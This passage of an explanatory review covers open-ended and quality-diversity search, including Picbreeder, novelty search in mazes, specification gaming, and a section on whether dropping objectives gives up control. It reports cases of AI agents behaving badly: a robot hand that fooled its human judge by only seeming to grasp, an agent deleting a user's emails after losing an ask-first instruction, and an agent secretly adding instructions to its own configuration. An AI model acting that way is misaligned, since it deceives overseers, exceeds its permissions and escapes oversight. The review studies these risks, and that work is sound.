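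Shihab and Afrin then repaired the model by adversarial training, which means training it on successful attacks until it scores them lower. They trained it on attacks from half of the problems and tested it on the other half. The search found exploits on 8 of the 54 test problems before the repair and on 2 to 4 afterwards, depending on the training run. The largest increase in score fell by less than half, from 0.333 to about 0.2.

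Attacks from the archive were no better for repairing the model than other attacks. The repaired model failed on 2 of the 54 problems whether it was trained on random edits, on attacks from the systematic pass or on only the strongest attacks. Training on unaltered solutions alone changed nothing. Shihab and Afrin therefore credit the repair to adversarial training, not to the archive's diversity, and claim only that the archive gives an auditor an organised record of failures. The experiment was also a weak test of diversity, because every exploit they found for the repair was a form of padding. Testing a model with several unrelated weaknesses would better show whether a varied set of attacks repairs more than a narrow one.

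## The case for human selectors

In quality-diversity search, people choose from the collection after the program has finished, whereas in interactive evolution they choose throughout. The program displays a few candidates, a person picks the ones they like, and the program breeds the next few from those. Nobody writes an objective. Supporters argue that people can recognise good or promising results that they could not have specified in advance.

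Human selectors could prevent some specification gaming. Sims's speed score ranked a falling tower above a clumsy walker, but anyone watching would have seen that the tower was only falling. Woolley and Stanley make a similar point about deception. When a two-legged robot falls on every attempt, a person can still see that its legs have begun to swing in a promising way, which would be very hard to express in a formula. They add that somebody has to write the fitness function anyway, and that a few minutes spent choosing candidates may be a better use of that person's knowledge.

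### From biomorphs to Picbreeder

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the idea in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), with a program that drew simple figures called biomorphs and let the user choose which ones would have offspring. Sims applied the method to images. In a 1993 museum exhibit, visitors chose the parents by standing in front of the pictures they preferred. Others have used it to sketch faces for the police and to improvise jazz.

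Tiredness soon became the main obstacle. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) cites Hideyuki Takagi's estimate that one person normally lasts 10 to 20 generations, which may be too few to produce anything notable. Some systems share the work by letting many people vote on the same population, but Secretan and colleagues argue that voting tends to produce mediocre results because people's tastes conflict.

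Picbreeder, their website for breeding pictures, lets users share the work without agreeing on what a picture should become. A user starts from random images or from an image that someone else has published. The site displays 15 candidates, the user picks one or more as parents, and the site displays 15 of their offspring. When satisfied, the user publishes the result, and another user can branch from it by breeding new images in a different direction. By 2011, users had published over 7,000 images from more than 140,000 generations of breeding, or about 20 generations per image.

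The best-known image, the Skull, took several users 74 generations to produce. Its ancestors included pictures that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, chosen by users who were not trying to breed a skull.

A small neural network generates each picture by calculating the brightness or colour of each pixel from its position. The network combines simple functions such as sine waves and bell curves. A bell curve is symmetrical about its centre, so one near the start of the network can make the whole picture symmetrical. Picbreeder evolves and gradually enlarges these networks with NEAT, the algorithm from the maze experiments.

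### Trying to breed the Skull on purpose

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested what happens when a formula replaces the users. They took six images from Picbreeder and set each as the target for the same algorithm and software. The fitness function compared each candidate with the target pixel by pixel, including changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels. A run succeeded if it scored above 0.75 out of 1. They made 20 runs for each target, with a population of 150 and a limit of 30,000 generations.

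| Target | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations to succeed (original) | Average connections in the network (original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 (1) | 23.4 (5) |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 (12) | 26.4 (7) |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 (12) | 24 (16) |
| Warp | 0 | None (5) | None (12) |
| Butterfly | 0 | None (90) | None (75) |
| Skull | 0 | None (74) | None (57) |

A full run tested 4.5 million images. The users who bred the Skull had seen about 1,100 images along its line of descent, and all the breeding on Picbreeder up to 2011 involved roughly 2.1 million.

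The fitness function worked when the search started close to the target. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct wiring for the Simple image, so that the program had to find only the five connection weights, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They blame the failures on deception. The user who bred the Eye went through about seven generations of images that looked nothing like an eye, whereas the one successful automated run went through images that did. A more accurate measure of resemblance would have given the user's intermediate images even lower scores. The score was correctly specified, since a perfect copy of the Skull would have received the maximum.

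The comparison is less favourable to human selectors than it first appears, because people and the formula were doing different tasks. Woolley and Stanley chose the formula's targets from images that Picbreeder users had already found without setting out to find them. They say that re-evolving the Skull from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person. They reply that what needs explaining is the steady supply of interesting pictures, not any single one. That is reasonable, but their experiment did not measure how many interesting pictures an automated search would find if it could also stop at any picture.

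Search guided by a written score can also do much better on the original task of recreating images bred by users. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) report in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?* that quality-diversity search matched such images far better than objective-based search did. Much of the failure in 2011 may therefore have come from throwing away images that scored badly, which an archive can prevent without a human selector.

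### What the networks look like inside

Woolley and Stanley consider the successful runs more worrying than the failures. The re-evolved Crescent looked right, but its network had nearly four times as many connections as the original. They explain that a score for resemblance rewards any small change that brings part of the picture closer to the target, so the search builds the image piece by piece and never finds the simple rule behind it.

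Their figures are also consistent with another explanation, that some of the difference in size may reflect how long the algorithm had been running. Among the ten runs they illustrate for each target, the best networks had between 15 and 34 connections, whether the original had 5 or 75. The automated copies of the simple images were larger than the originals, but the failed attempts at the Butterfly and the Skull were much smaller. The Simple image also came from Picbreeder's first generation, before NEAT had added anything to it.

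In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) looked more closely at how such networks are organised. They took the structure of the evolved Skull network, gave it new random weights and trained it by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce a network's error. The trained copy produced an effectively identical picture.

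Because the input is only a position in the picture, Kumar and colleagues could draw what every neuron in each network calculated. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appeared early and lasted through the later layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, the earlier layers contained unrelated patterns, and the two sides became symmetrical only at the final output. Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time. Some changes to the Picbreeder network opened the Skull's mouth or made it wink, while changes to the copy distorted the picture with no recognisable order.

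In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly retrained networks to change one part of a picture, such as opening and closing the Skull's mouth, and measured the damage to the rest. Over 30 cycles, the Picbreeder networks for the Skull, Butterfly and Apple were damaged less than networks trained by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. The advantage disappeared when the new target was the Skull with an arbitrary X painted on one side. Most of the other targets were made by changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network, which may have favoured that network, but it also did better on two targets made with an image editor.

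Neither study isolates the effect of human choice. The Picbreeder networks started small and grew as they evolved, while gradient descent adjusted networks whose structure was fixed from the start. Kumar and colleagues say they are not arguing for Picbreeder's method over conventional training. A fairer test would run the same algorithm with and without human selectors, as the 2011 experiment did, but on targets that both versions can reach.

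Users chose pictures by eye and never looked inside the networks, but they could still select for orderly ones because they saw each picture's offspring. The offspring of the orderly Skull would include skulls with different mouths, while those of the disorderly copy would mostly be spoiled skulls. Networks that varied in appealing ways would therefore tend to have more descendants.

### A person and novelty search together

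The obvious remedy for user fatigue is to let a program do most of the searching. In their 2013 experiments, Woolley and Stanley gave the user a screen of 12 robots, each drawn as a path through a maze. After selecting the promising ones, the user pressed one of three buttons. *Step* bred one new generation, as in ordinary interactive evolution. *Novelty* ran a novelty search from the selected robots until it had found enough behaviours unlike any seen so far. *Optimize* improved the selected robots, as measured by the usual score for closeness to the goal.

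Six people who knew the field each solved the medium and hard mazes five times. Woolley and Stanley compared these 30 runs per maze with 30 runs of each automatic method. One automatic method rewarded robots for passing points along the correct route, to compensate for people being able to see the way through.

| Method | Average evaluations, medium maze | Average evaluations, hard maze |
|---|---|---|
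| Person with novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Score for following the correct route | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Score for closeness to the goal | 55,066 | Only 4 of 30 runs succeeded |

The hybrid was faster than novelty search alone, even counting the time people spent looking at the screen. It took about five minutes on the medium maze (2.8 times faster) and seven on the hard one (3.5 times faster). Users made only about 30 choices per run. They pressed *Novelty* most often, for 48 per cent of their choices on the medium maze and 59 per cent on the hard one.

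Knowing the route does not fully explain the advantage, since searching with the score that rewarded following the route took more than three times as many evaluations as the hybrid on both mazes. Woolley and Stanley suggest that people also noticed warning signs, such as a robot looping back on itself. But the users all knew they were supposed to reach the goal, and the screen highlighted any robot that did, so they had an objective even though they did not have to turn it into a formula. The result is good evidence that people can judge progress towards a known goal, but weaker evidence about searching without one.

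In *Novelty-assisted Interactive Evolution Of Control Behaviors*, Woolley (2012) tested the hybrid on a simulated octopus arm that had to touch six targets. The hybrid needed an average of 3,165 evaluations over 20 runs, compared with 8,860 for a search that scored the arm's distance from each target. Novelty search alone did not reliably find a solution. Woolley was the only selector, so the test is weak evidence of how other people would do. The hybrid also produced slightly larger networks than the scored search, although in the mazes its networks had been much smaller.

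People can also benefit when MAP-Elites supplies the variety. In *From Metrics to Meaning* (2024), 808 participants used interactive evolution to design a simple two-dimensional car while seeing galleries of suggestions. Galleries from MAP-Elites led to better designs than random ones did and kept people more engaged.

### Tiredness and small samples

Branching spreads the work but needs enough willing people. Picbreeder had received almost 90,000 visits by 2011, and Secretan and colleagues report that most visitors showed little interest in evolving anything. Those who stayed could take in 15 still images at a glance. Moving candidates take much longer to judge. If Sims had watched 240 new creatures for ten seconds each in every one of 100 generations, one run would have taken him about 67 hours.

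Woolley met this problem with the octopus arm, where judging 12 animated candidates, each reaching for six targets, took ten minutes. He therefore added two summaries that the selector could lay over the animation. One traced the path of the arm's tip. The other showed novelty search's behaviour descriptor, which recorded the tip's final position and angle for each target. The summaries saved effort, but a selector who relied on the descriptor would again be judging by a written measure. That selector could not tell an arm that thrashed about before stopping in the right place from one that reached it smoothly.

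In the maze hybrid, the person also sees only a small share of the candidates. Thirty screens of 12 robots show 360, about 5 per cent of the average number tested on the medium maze. After a *Novelty* step, the program chooses which robots to display by how far they stop from where earlier robots stopped. A robot with a better way of turning corners may never appear on screen if it stops where others have. The person can reject useless novelty but cannot choose a robot that the novelty measure has filtered out.

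### Judging by appearance

Pictures are unusually easy for a human selector to judge. As Kumar and colleagues point out, a Picbreeder image displays the network's output for every possible input, so a user who sees the image sees everything the network does. Someone who watches the octopus arm touch six targets sees only six cases. The controller might have a general way of reaching, or it might fail on a seventh target, and the six successful reaches could look equally good in both cases.

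Even a selector who knows everything about the output can miss differences in the network that produced it. A user shown the two Skulls side by side would have no reason to prefer the one with the orderly network, which is why Kumar and colleagues call the trained copy an "imposter". Breeding from both would reveal the difference, but someone choosing a finished product would not normally do that.

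The more serious risk is that selectors favour candidates that look good over those that are good. On Picbreeder the two are the same, because users want pictures that they like looking at. They can differ when appearance stands in for something else. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot hand trained with human feedback to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it seemed to the person watching to be grasping the object. This happened even though no one had written a formula for grasping, because the person judged success from the camera view.

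In the terms used earlier for Goodhart's law, the goal G is a real grasp, the measure M is how convincing the video looks, and the discrepancy ξ comes from everything the camera misses. A second camera would have exposed this trick, but not a fault that is invisible from every angle, such as a grip that holds only this object. The selector has to know what to check, which can require much of the knowledge needed to write a good objective.

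Human selection still offers some protection that a speed score does not. A person who notices a trick can stop choosing it immediately, without working out a rule that excludes it. Woolley and Stanley also expect people's criteria to change as they see what the search produces. This protection works best against crude exploits, such as Sims's towers, and is weakest when an exploit looks like success.

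### Models trained on human choices

Researchers can save people's time by collecting some of their choices and training a model to predict the rest. An early system by Szumlanski and colleagues combined users' votes into a fitness function, which an ordinary genetic algorithm used to evolve characters for an interactive story. Secretan and colleagues object that this turned a large amount of human input into a single objective, and so did not encourage a variety of results.

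A common modern method asks people to compare candidates in pairs. The model gives each candidate x a score r(x), and training adjusts the scores to fit the choices by the rule

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A about 88 per cent of the time. After training, it can score millions of candidates that nobody has looked at.

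Suppose people had chosen the better walker from each pair of Sims's early creatures, and the better walker had always been the faster one too. A model that learned to score speed alone would predict every choice correctly. If the program then bred for a high r, it could evolve the falling towers again. People would have rejected the towers, but none appeared in the pairs they compared.

A fixed model acts as a written rule, even though its weights were learned. It gives a candidate the same score however often the candidate appears, and the search can exploit any gap between that score and what people want. The same applies to a fixed language model that judges what is interesting. Asking people about the newest candidates and retraining the model can close gaps as they appear, but this takes some of the time the model was meant to save.

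People's judgements can also replace the behaviour descriptor. Researchers can ask people which of two candidates is more like a third, and train a model to place similar candidates close together. MAP-Elites can then use these positions to sort candidates into its grid. This could help with towers that fall in different directions, since most people would call them the same behaviour and the model could put them in one cell. The designer would not have to decide beforehand that direction was irrelevant.

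Judgements of similarity do not show which candidates are good, so the program still needs a score or a person to choose within each cell. The learned grid can also misplace unfamiliar candidates. If it places two nearly identical towers far apart, the search will store both as different discoveries until somebody looks at them and corrects the model.

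## The case that dropping objectives gives up control

Human selectors can stop a search that is going wrong, but only while they are watching it. Most open-ended searches would run too fast for people to watch and would have no written goal. Ecoffet and colleagues warn that researchers may then have no reliable way to influence what the search produces. They describe a tension between creativity and control that few people have studied. They offer few confident recommendations and do not propose a return to fixed objectives.

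### Three layers of incentives

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three layers that can differ from one another. The first is the experimenter's ideal objective, which includes the unstated hope that nobody gets hurt. The second is the set of explicit incentives that the algorithm applies. If the search produces agents that can learn, there is a third layer of agent incentives, which are whatever those agents in effect pursue.

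| Layer | Sims's search for locomotion | Biological evolution, viewed as a search for intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | Creatures that crawl or walk | Beneficial general intelligence |
| Explicit incentive | Ground speed | Survival and reproduction |
| Agent incentives | None, because the creatures could not learn | Hunger, sexual desire and other drives |

Sims's towers came from a gap between his ideal objective and his explicit incentive. Agent incentives, such as hunger, can also go wrong. Hunger drove human ancestors to take in energy, which helped them survive. But Ecoffet and colleagues point out that in rich countries today, obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does. The drive stayed the same while the surroundings changed, so it no longer serves its original purpose.

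An experimenter who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy directly, but one who hopes that an open-ended search will produce intelligence may reward only survival, on the theory that competition to survive will eventually favour intelligence. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the second experimenter to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but does not design the products.

This also makes errors harder to repair. Sims could see that his measure rewarded falling, so he changed it. An experimenter who dislikes what evolved under a rule of survival has to guess which change to the rules would produce a better result. The effect of any change appears only after many generations of competition between agents.

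### Biological evolution as a test case

Ecoffet and colleagues consider evolution as if someone had run it to produce beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentive, to survive and reproduce, doesn't include that goal, yet it produced human intelligence, which engineers had not matched in 2020, when the paper was written. Humans then stopped serving that incentive. They use birth control, and they put effort into art, justice and friendship that could have gone into having more children.

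A safety researcher would normally count this as a failure, because the agents pursue something other than what the search selected for. Ecoffet and colleagues think it was largely fortunate. In their view, nearly everything morally valuable in human life exists because people could question their inherited drives, and a society that single-mindedly maximised reproduction would get rid of most of it.

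Their example conflicts with a standard argument in AI safety. In that argument, a very capable agent whose only goal is to make paperclips takes over the planet's resources to do so. The argument depends on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent can be highly intelligent and still pursue a worthless goal. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that such an agent is probably possible. But the agent is dangerous because it is faithful to a bad objective, so making agents more faithful to their explicit incentives helps only if those incentives are good.

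The example is flawed because the judges are products of the process they are judging. Any species that could reflect on its values would probably approve of them. A different run of evolution might have produced intelligent creatures that also outgrew their drives, but whose considered values humans would find appalling. Ecoffet and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They say that safety may depend on whether evolved agents would respect the moral worth of humans, and that rational agents are more likely to converge on the same morality if objective moral truths exist, which philosophers dispute.

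### Unpredictability by definition

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, take a firmer line. They argue that safety work must come before anyone deploys open-ended AI agents, because such agents are unpredictable by their nature. They start from a definition that Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) gave in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. An observer studies the first t things that a system produces and then tries to predict the one numbered T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

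- Novelty: for any t and T there is a later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: if t < t′ < T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Novelty means that some later product is always harder to predict, and learnability means that studying more of the past always helps. A television showing static isn't novel once the observer has learned the odds for each pixel. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, what it shows isn't learnable, because the observer can't use past channels to predict the next one.

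Sheth and colleagues conclude that an inspector who approves the system today will always face later products that are harder to predict, some of which may be dangerous. The claim about predictability follows from the definition, but it is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the prediction error equals the distance ahead, ℓ(t, T) = T − t, which satisfies both conditions. An inspector who has seen 10 products has an error of 90 when predicting the hundredth, while one who has seen 99 has an error of only 1. Long-range forecasts fail in this system, but an inspector who keeps up with new products can still predict the next one.

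The definition also allows the error to rise forever without becoming large. If ℓ(t, T) = 1 − 1/(T − t + 1), each product is harder to predict than the last, but the error never reaches 1. A product can also be hard to predict without being dangerous. For example, nobody can predict which tune a music-composing program will produce next, but we can safely assume it will produce a tune.

Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended because it kept discovering strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from. But AlphaGo had a fixed objective, which was to win at Go. So under their definition, a system can be unpredictable even with a fixed objective.

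Sheth and colleagues reply that a fixed reward at least gives a basis for predicting that high-reward behaviour is more likely than low-reward behaviour. A spectator could not foresee AlphaGo's moves but could foresee that it would win. A search without an objective gives up that kind of prediction. However, the prediction's usefulness depends on the objective. Sims could have predicted that his creatures would become fast, but they did so by falling over.

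### Drifting values and late oversight

Sheth and colleagues also expect alignment, the match between what a system does and what people value, to drift. A system may pass a test and later fail it because the system has changed. Components that are each harmless may also cause harm when they interact. The researchers acknowledge that drift does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. It is a prediction about how real systems will develop, and it applies most directly to systems that alter themselves, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code.

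Their third concern is that oversight will fall behind. Rules that suited an early version may not suit a later one, and people may be unable to reconstruct how a result came about. They describe a three-way trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two must worsen the third. They offer no proof or measurement for this, and a badly designed search could presumably be improved on all three at once.

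They report no experiments of their own. Their evidence is a set of incidents from 2026 involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can connect to their own accounts:

- An agent began deleting a user's emails after it shortened its working memory and lost an instruction to ask before acting. The user could not stop it remotely.
- Another agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. Its owner noticed the change in its behaviour two weeks later.
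- A public registry of add-on skills for the agents grew to more than 5,400 entries, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities.

Sheth and colleagues call such agents precursors rather than fully open-ended systems, and their accounts come from press reports and company posts. The agent that deleted the emails was still pursuing its assigned task, so the case shows that a long-running agent can lose a constraint but doesn't show that lacking an objective was the cause. The self-editing agent is closer to what they fear, since it changed its own guiding instructions without anyone checking. Neither case includes a comparison with a similar agent that had a fixed objective.

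Their proposed remedies include monitors that pass doubtful cases to more careful reviewers, exploration that stays close to behaviour already known to be safe, and a budget for how much each product may differ from the last. This budget limits the pace of change but not its direction, so a hundred steps of one unit each can still carry a search a hundred units from where it started. The slower pace gives the overseers time, but that is useful only if they can recognise a bad direction.

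### The argument that open-endedness is necessary

Hughes and colleagues accept much of the concern about safety but think that AI cannot become superhuman without open-endedness. They define a superhuman intelligence as one that would outperform every human at a wide range of tasks. Humans add to knowledge by inventing new things that others can learn from, so a superhuman system would have to do so too. They argue that training on a fixed collection of data cannot achieve this, because an observer who had fully modelled the collection would find nothing new in the output. The system would have to propose ideas, test them and learn from the results.

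One objection is that a machine might be superhuman at many set tasks without inventing new things indefinitely. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that anyone must drop objectives, because the definition it relies on includes AlphaGo, which was trained to win at Go. The argument supports building systems that keep discovering things, but it doesn't settle whether a written goal should guide them.

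Hughes and colleagues treat safety as part of making these systems useful. If people can no longer understand what a system produces, its output is no longer learnable for them, so by definition the system is no longer open-ended to them. This definition offers little protection, because the system would keep running even if it no longer counted as open-ended. They say that directing such a system while keeping it open-ended is an unsolved problem. They also see open-endedness as a source of safety, because a society will need new solutions to failures it did not foresee.

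The systems they describe eventually run out of novelty. AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, began to level off after about a month of training. POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with robots that cross them, would stop producing anything new once its robots could cross every course its settings allow. The hopes and fears about endless discovery therefore go well beyond what these systems did.

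Jeff Clune, one of POET's designers, proposes going much further in *AI-GAs* (2019), with algorithms that would generate general intelligence by inventing their own training environments. He does not claim to know how to reward an environment generator, but his most promising suggestion is to favour environments that are neither too easy nor too hard to learn from, and that agents trained in earlier ones master faster than beginners do. Neither condition requires the environments to be useful to people, and Clune says that how to keep them relevant to the human world is a major open question. He suggests using simulators that follow real physics, or tasks drawn from the internet.

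Clune accepts that the result might be an alien intelligence. He expects that humans could learn to communicate with it if it were truly general, and thinks it would be fascinating either way. But being able to communicate with it would not guarantee control over it. Useful results can also look strange. In one experiment, Clune's group trained a network to generate teaching material for a second network, which had to recognise handwritten digits. The images looked nothing like digits, but the second network learned to recognise real digits four times faster from them than from real examples. This search had a fixed objective, so having one does not guarantee that people will understand the results either.

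### Whether repeated runs end alike

If repeated runs of an open-ended search ended in similar places, researchers could use early runs to predict later ones. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould doubted that natural evolution is this repeatable, arguing that human-level intelligence would probably not reappear if life's history started again. Ecoffet and colleagues find the evidence from nature and the laboratory too mixed for a simple conclusion.

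The titles of two laboratory studies show the disagreement over how much evolution depends on history. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports that a virus's history affected its genes but not its traits. *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins* instead emphasizes the role of history and chance in how proteins evolved. The virus result is more encouraging for control, since a designer usually cares what a candidate does and not which genome makes it do so.

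The evidence from digital evolution is also mixed. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) used Avida, a system of self-copying programs, to study which of many possible first programs would become the ancestor of later digital life. In 200 repeated runs, the ancestor of the most common final program was one of the three fittest starting programs more than half the time. Someone who knew the starting programs' fitness could therefore have made a good guess, but would still often have been wrong.

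Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, studied when an outcome becomes likely. They evolved small computer programs to classify numbers as small, large or neither. Of 1,000 runs, 529 ended at the same local optimum, which solved 75 per cent of the test cases, and only 3 found a full solution. They then restarted each of the three successful runs 100 times from every generation, with different random choices, and counted how many restarts succeeded.

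In one run, the chance of success jumped from 1 to 40 per cent between two generations, while the best score in the population stayed at 75 per cent and the main line of descent did not change. In another run, the chance rose from 5 to 62 per cent as the best score went from 75 to 76. In the remaining run, the chance sometimes fell substantially as the population evolved.

This search had an objective and covered only one simple problem, and the three runs were rare successes, so it does not show how an open-ended search behaves. It does suggest that a search's exceptional results can be hard to predict even when its usual result is easy to predict. If harmful abilities arise in the same way, someone who monitors only the best score could miss the moment when such an ability becomes likely.

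Restarting also takes too much computation to provide a warning during a search. Explaining these three runs required nearly 37,000 more. Ferguson and Lalejini say the method couldn't guide a search in progress, because measuring the search's prospects would take longer than letting it finish.

### Steering by selective breeding

A process can be hard to predict and still be easy to steer. People who first bred wolves for docility could not have described a modern dog, but they could keep choosing the gentler animals. Ecoffet and colleagues cite an experiment in which breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations. Evolution had not shaped either species for human purposes, but breeding them for a purpose changed both quickly.

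They contrast this with two attempts to intervene in nature. Killer bees came from an effort to increase honey production. People released cane toads in Australia to solve an existing problem, but the toads did great ecological damage and left the problem unsolved.

The difference seems to be who controls reproduction. A fox breeder inspects each animal, decides which ones have young and can stop at any time, while nobody controls which toads breed. A search inside a computer is like the fox farm, because the program makes every copy and its operator can switch it off. The toad comparison fits better once people release what the search produces, especially if it can copy or change itself.

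Breeding also brings an objective back. The fox breeders wanted tameness and could judge it by watching the animals. Steering an open-ended search this way would leave the first stage without an objective but add one in the second, which could then suffer from specification gaming like any other selection. An animal that only seemed tame during inspections would pass. The foxes show that evolved creatures can respond quickly to selection for a visible trait, but they are weaker evidence about traits that are hard to observe, such as how an agent would behave when nobody was checking.

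A designer can also have a large influence on a search without writing a goal, by changing the environment. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from their maze, novelty search nearly always failed, although the selection rule was the same. But Lehman and Stanley knew where the goal was and which walls kept robots near it. A designer who does not know what the search will find has no such knowledge to guide where the walls should go.

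### Tests that would measure control

One of several experiments that Ecoffet and colleagues proposed in 2020 is to run an open-ended search for a fixed time, split it into copies with different random choices, and see how far the copies diverge. Ferguson and Lalejini used essentially this design for their restarts, but with a goal-directed search. They also list earlier studies that used restarts in Avida to examine what made traits such as associative learning likely to evolve. Those studies did not test whether an experimenter could steer evolution towards a trait.

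With a small change, the experiment could test steering. Ferguson and Lalejini suggest changing something at the restart, such as the selection rule. Suppose 100 copies continue under the old rule and 100 under a new one, and a desired behaviour appears in 10 of the first group and 60 of the second. The new rule then raises the behaviour's frequency by 50 percentage points when introduced at that stage of the search. Repeating the comparison from earlier and later starting points would show when intervention still works.

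Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest training a controller that receives an exact statement of the ideal objective and chooses the explicit incentives. Real experimenters rarely have such a statement, but providing one separates the difficulty of stating the goal from the difficulty of steering the search. If the controller still failed, that would show that the search itself is hard to steer.

Other tests check whether a search can avoid dangerous discoveries altogether. In one, MAP-Elites has to find good solutions for a list of wanted niches without finding a high-scoring solution for any unwanted one. In a simpler version, novelty search has to discover as many ways of moving as possible without testing any robot that hits a wall.

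Requirements that something never happen during a search are hard to meet. If each new candidate has a 1 per cent chance of crashing, the chance of at least one crash in 100 tests is about 63 per cent. Lehman and Stanley allowed 250,000 tests in a maze run. To keep the chance of any crash in that many below 5 per cent, the risk per candidate would have to be about one in five million. The program would need to identify dangerous candidates before running them, but a search for novelty favours candidates unlike those already tested. Banning an unwanted niche may also put a wanted one out of reach, if the unwanted niche contains the stepping stone to it.

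Neither Hughes and colleagues nor Sheth and colleagues report results from the niche test or the wall test. In 2026, Sheth and colleagues were still asking for benchmarks that are designed for open-ended systems and change as the systems do. Ecoffet and colleagues also suggested checking whether a person working with novelty search gets safer results. Woolley and Stanley had tested this combination in mazes, but they compared the speed of the search and the size of the networks it produced, not safety.

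## Whether the behaviour descriptor is an objective in disguise

Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, and Lehman and Stanley credit this to its having no goal. A sceptic can reply that the behaviour descriptor supplied the goal, because the program described each robot by where it stopped and the task was to stop in a particular place. The dispute matters for specification gaming because, if a descriptor works only when it captures what the designer cares about, the designer can get it wrong, just as with a written score.

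Lehman and Stanley deliberately used the robot's end position as the descriptor. They explain that what matters in a maze is reaching a certain location, not how the robot travels, and that the measure must capture the differences in behaviour the experimenter hopes to detect. But the descriptor did not include the goal's location, so a robot that stayed at the start and one that reached the goal could earn the same reward. The designers had chosen the quantity that mattered without specifying the value they wanted, and it is unclear how much of the success came from that choice.

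### Variations on the hard maze

Lehman and Stanley varied the descriptor in the walled version of the hard maze, with 40 runs for each variation. They lengthened the descriptor by recording the robot's position up to 200 times as it moved through the maze, which gives up to 400 numbers. Two robots that stopped at the same spot now counted as different if they had taken different routes. Even with 400 numbers, the search reached the goal consistently and with no significant loss of performance, although it could have been filled with pointless detours.

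They also made the descriptor coarser by laying a grid over the maze and recording only the square where the robot stopped. They tried 24 grids, and only four of the 960 runs failed to find the goal within 500,000 evaluations. The worst grid, four by four, distinguished only 16 behaviours and needed 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times as many as the original descriptor. Resolution is still a problem in quality-diversity search. Most methods there divide the behaviour space into separate regions, according to *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025).

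Neither change tests the sceptic's explanation directly, because a list of 200 positions and a grid of 16 squares both record where a robot went. Lehman and Stanley came closer in another experiment, which used the fitness score itself as the descriptor. That score depends only on the robot's distance from the goal, so the program rewarded robots for stopping at a new distance, whether longer or shorter. This version solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. Ordinary fitness-based search solved it in 4 or 3, depending on which of the paper's two figures is right. The difference is significant on their one-sided test with either figure (p is about 0.04 with 4 and 0.02 with 3), but with 4 it would not be significant on a two-sided test at the usual threshold.

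These runs give a rough estimate of how much each change helped. Rewarding new distances instead of short ones added 7 or 8 successes, even though the program used the same information. Rewarding new positions instead of new distances added another 28. On this one maze, dropping the goal helped, but most of the gain came with the better descriptor.

Distance to the goal is a poor descriptor because it can make different behaviours look the same. Suppose the goal is at (0, 0), one robot stops in a dead end at (3, 4), and another stops at (−5, 0), in the corridor that leads to the goal. Both are 5 units from the goal, so if behaviour is described by distance, the second robot adds no novelty. If it is described by position, the two behaviours differ, with a squared distance of 80 between them. Lehman and Stanley conclude that merging behaviours does harm when it hides a stepping stone, and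 that features with no bearing on the objective are probably better merged. Following that advice requires knowing the objective.

### Which behaviours should count as the same

*Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (Kistemaker and Whiteson, 2011) makes this idea more precise by defining a candidate's potential as the probability that its descendants will reach a given fitness after a given number of mutations. A good descriptor merges candidates with similar potential and separates those with different potential.

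They tested this on a 100 by 100 grid. Each candidate was a set of four points that all started in one corner, and mutation moved each point by up to three cells in each direction. The task was to get one particular point to the opposite corner, so the other three were irrelevant. They made 70 runs with each descriptor and stopped any run that had not succeeded after two million evaluations.

| What the descriptor recorded | Result over 70 runs |
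|---|---|
| All four points | 29 runs failed |
| The relevant point and two others | 21 runs failed |
| The relevant point | 63,440 evaluations on average |
| The relevant point, with the grid folded along the line from start to goal | 27,427 evaluations on average |
| The relevant point, with the grid folded along the other diagonal | 64 runs failed |

Folding the grid means giving each cell the same description as its mirror image. A fold along the line from start to goal merges cells such as (10, 60) and (60, 10), which are equally good positions. A fold along the other diagonal merges the goal with the start, so a candidate that reaches the goal looks the same as one that never moved. Both folds produce a behaviour space of the same size. The first fold is the helpful one, but choosing it requires knowing where the goal is, so it comes close to being a disguised objective. However, using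 the plain position as the descriptor also worked, and that doesn't require knowing where the goal is.

Another test on the same artificial grid may explain why the search was slow with the four-by-four maze grid. When Kistemaker and Whiteson merged neighbouring cells into larger squares, the search slowed only once the squares were larger than a typical mutation. All candidates inside a square look alike, so the search is random there until one crosses the border.

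### The puzzle of the star maze

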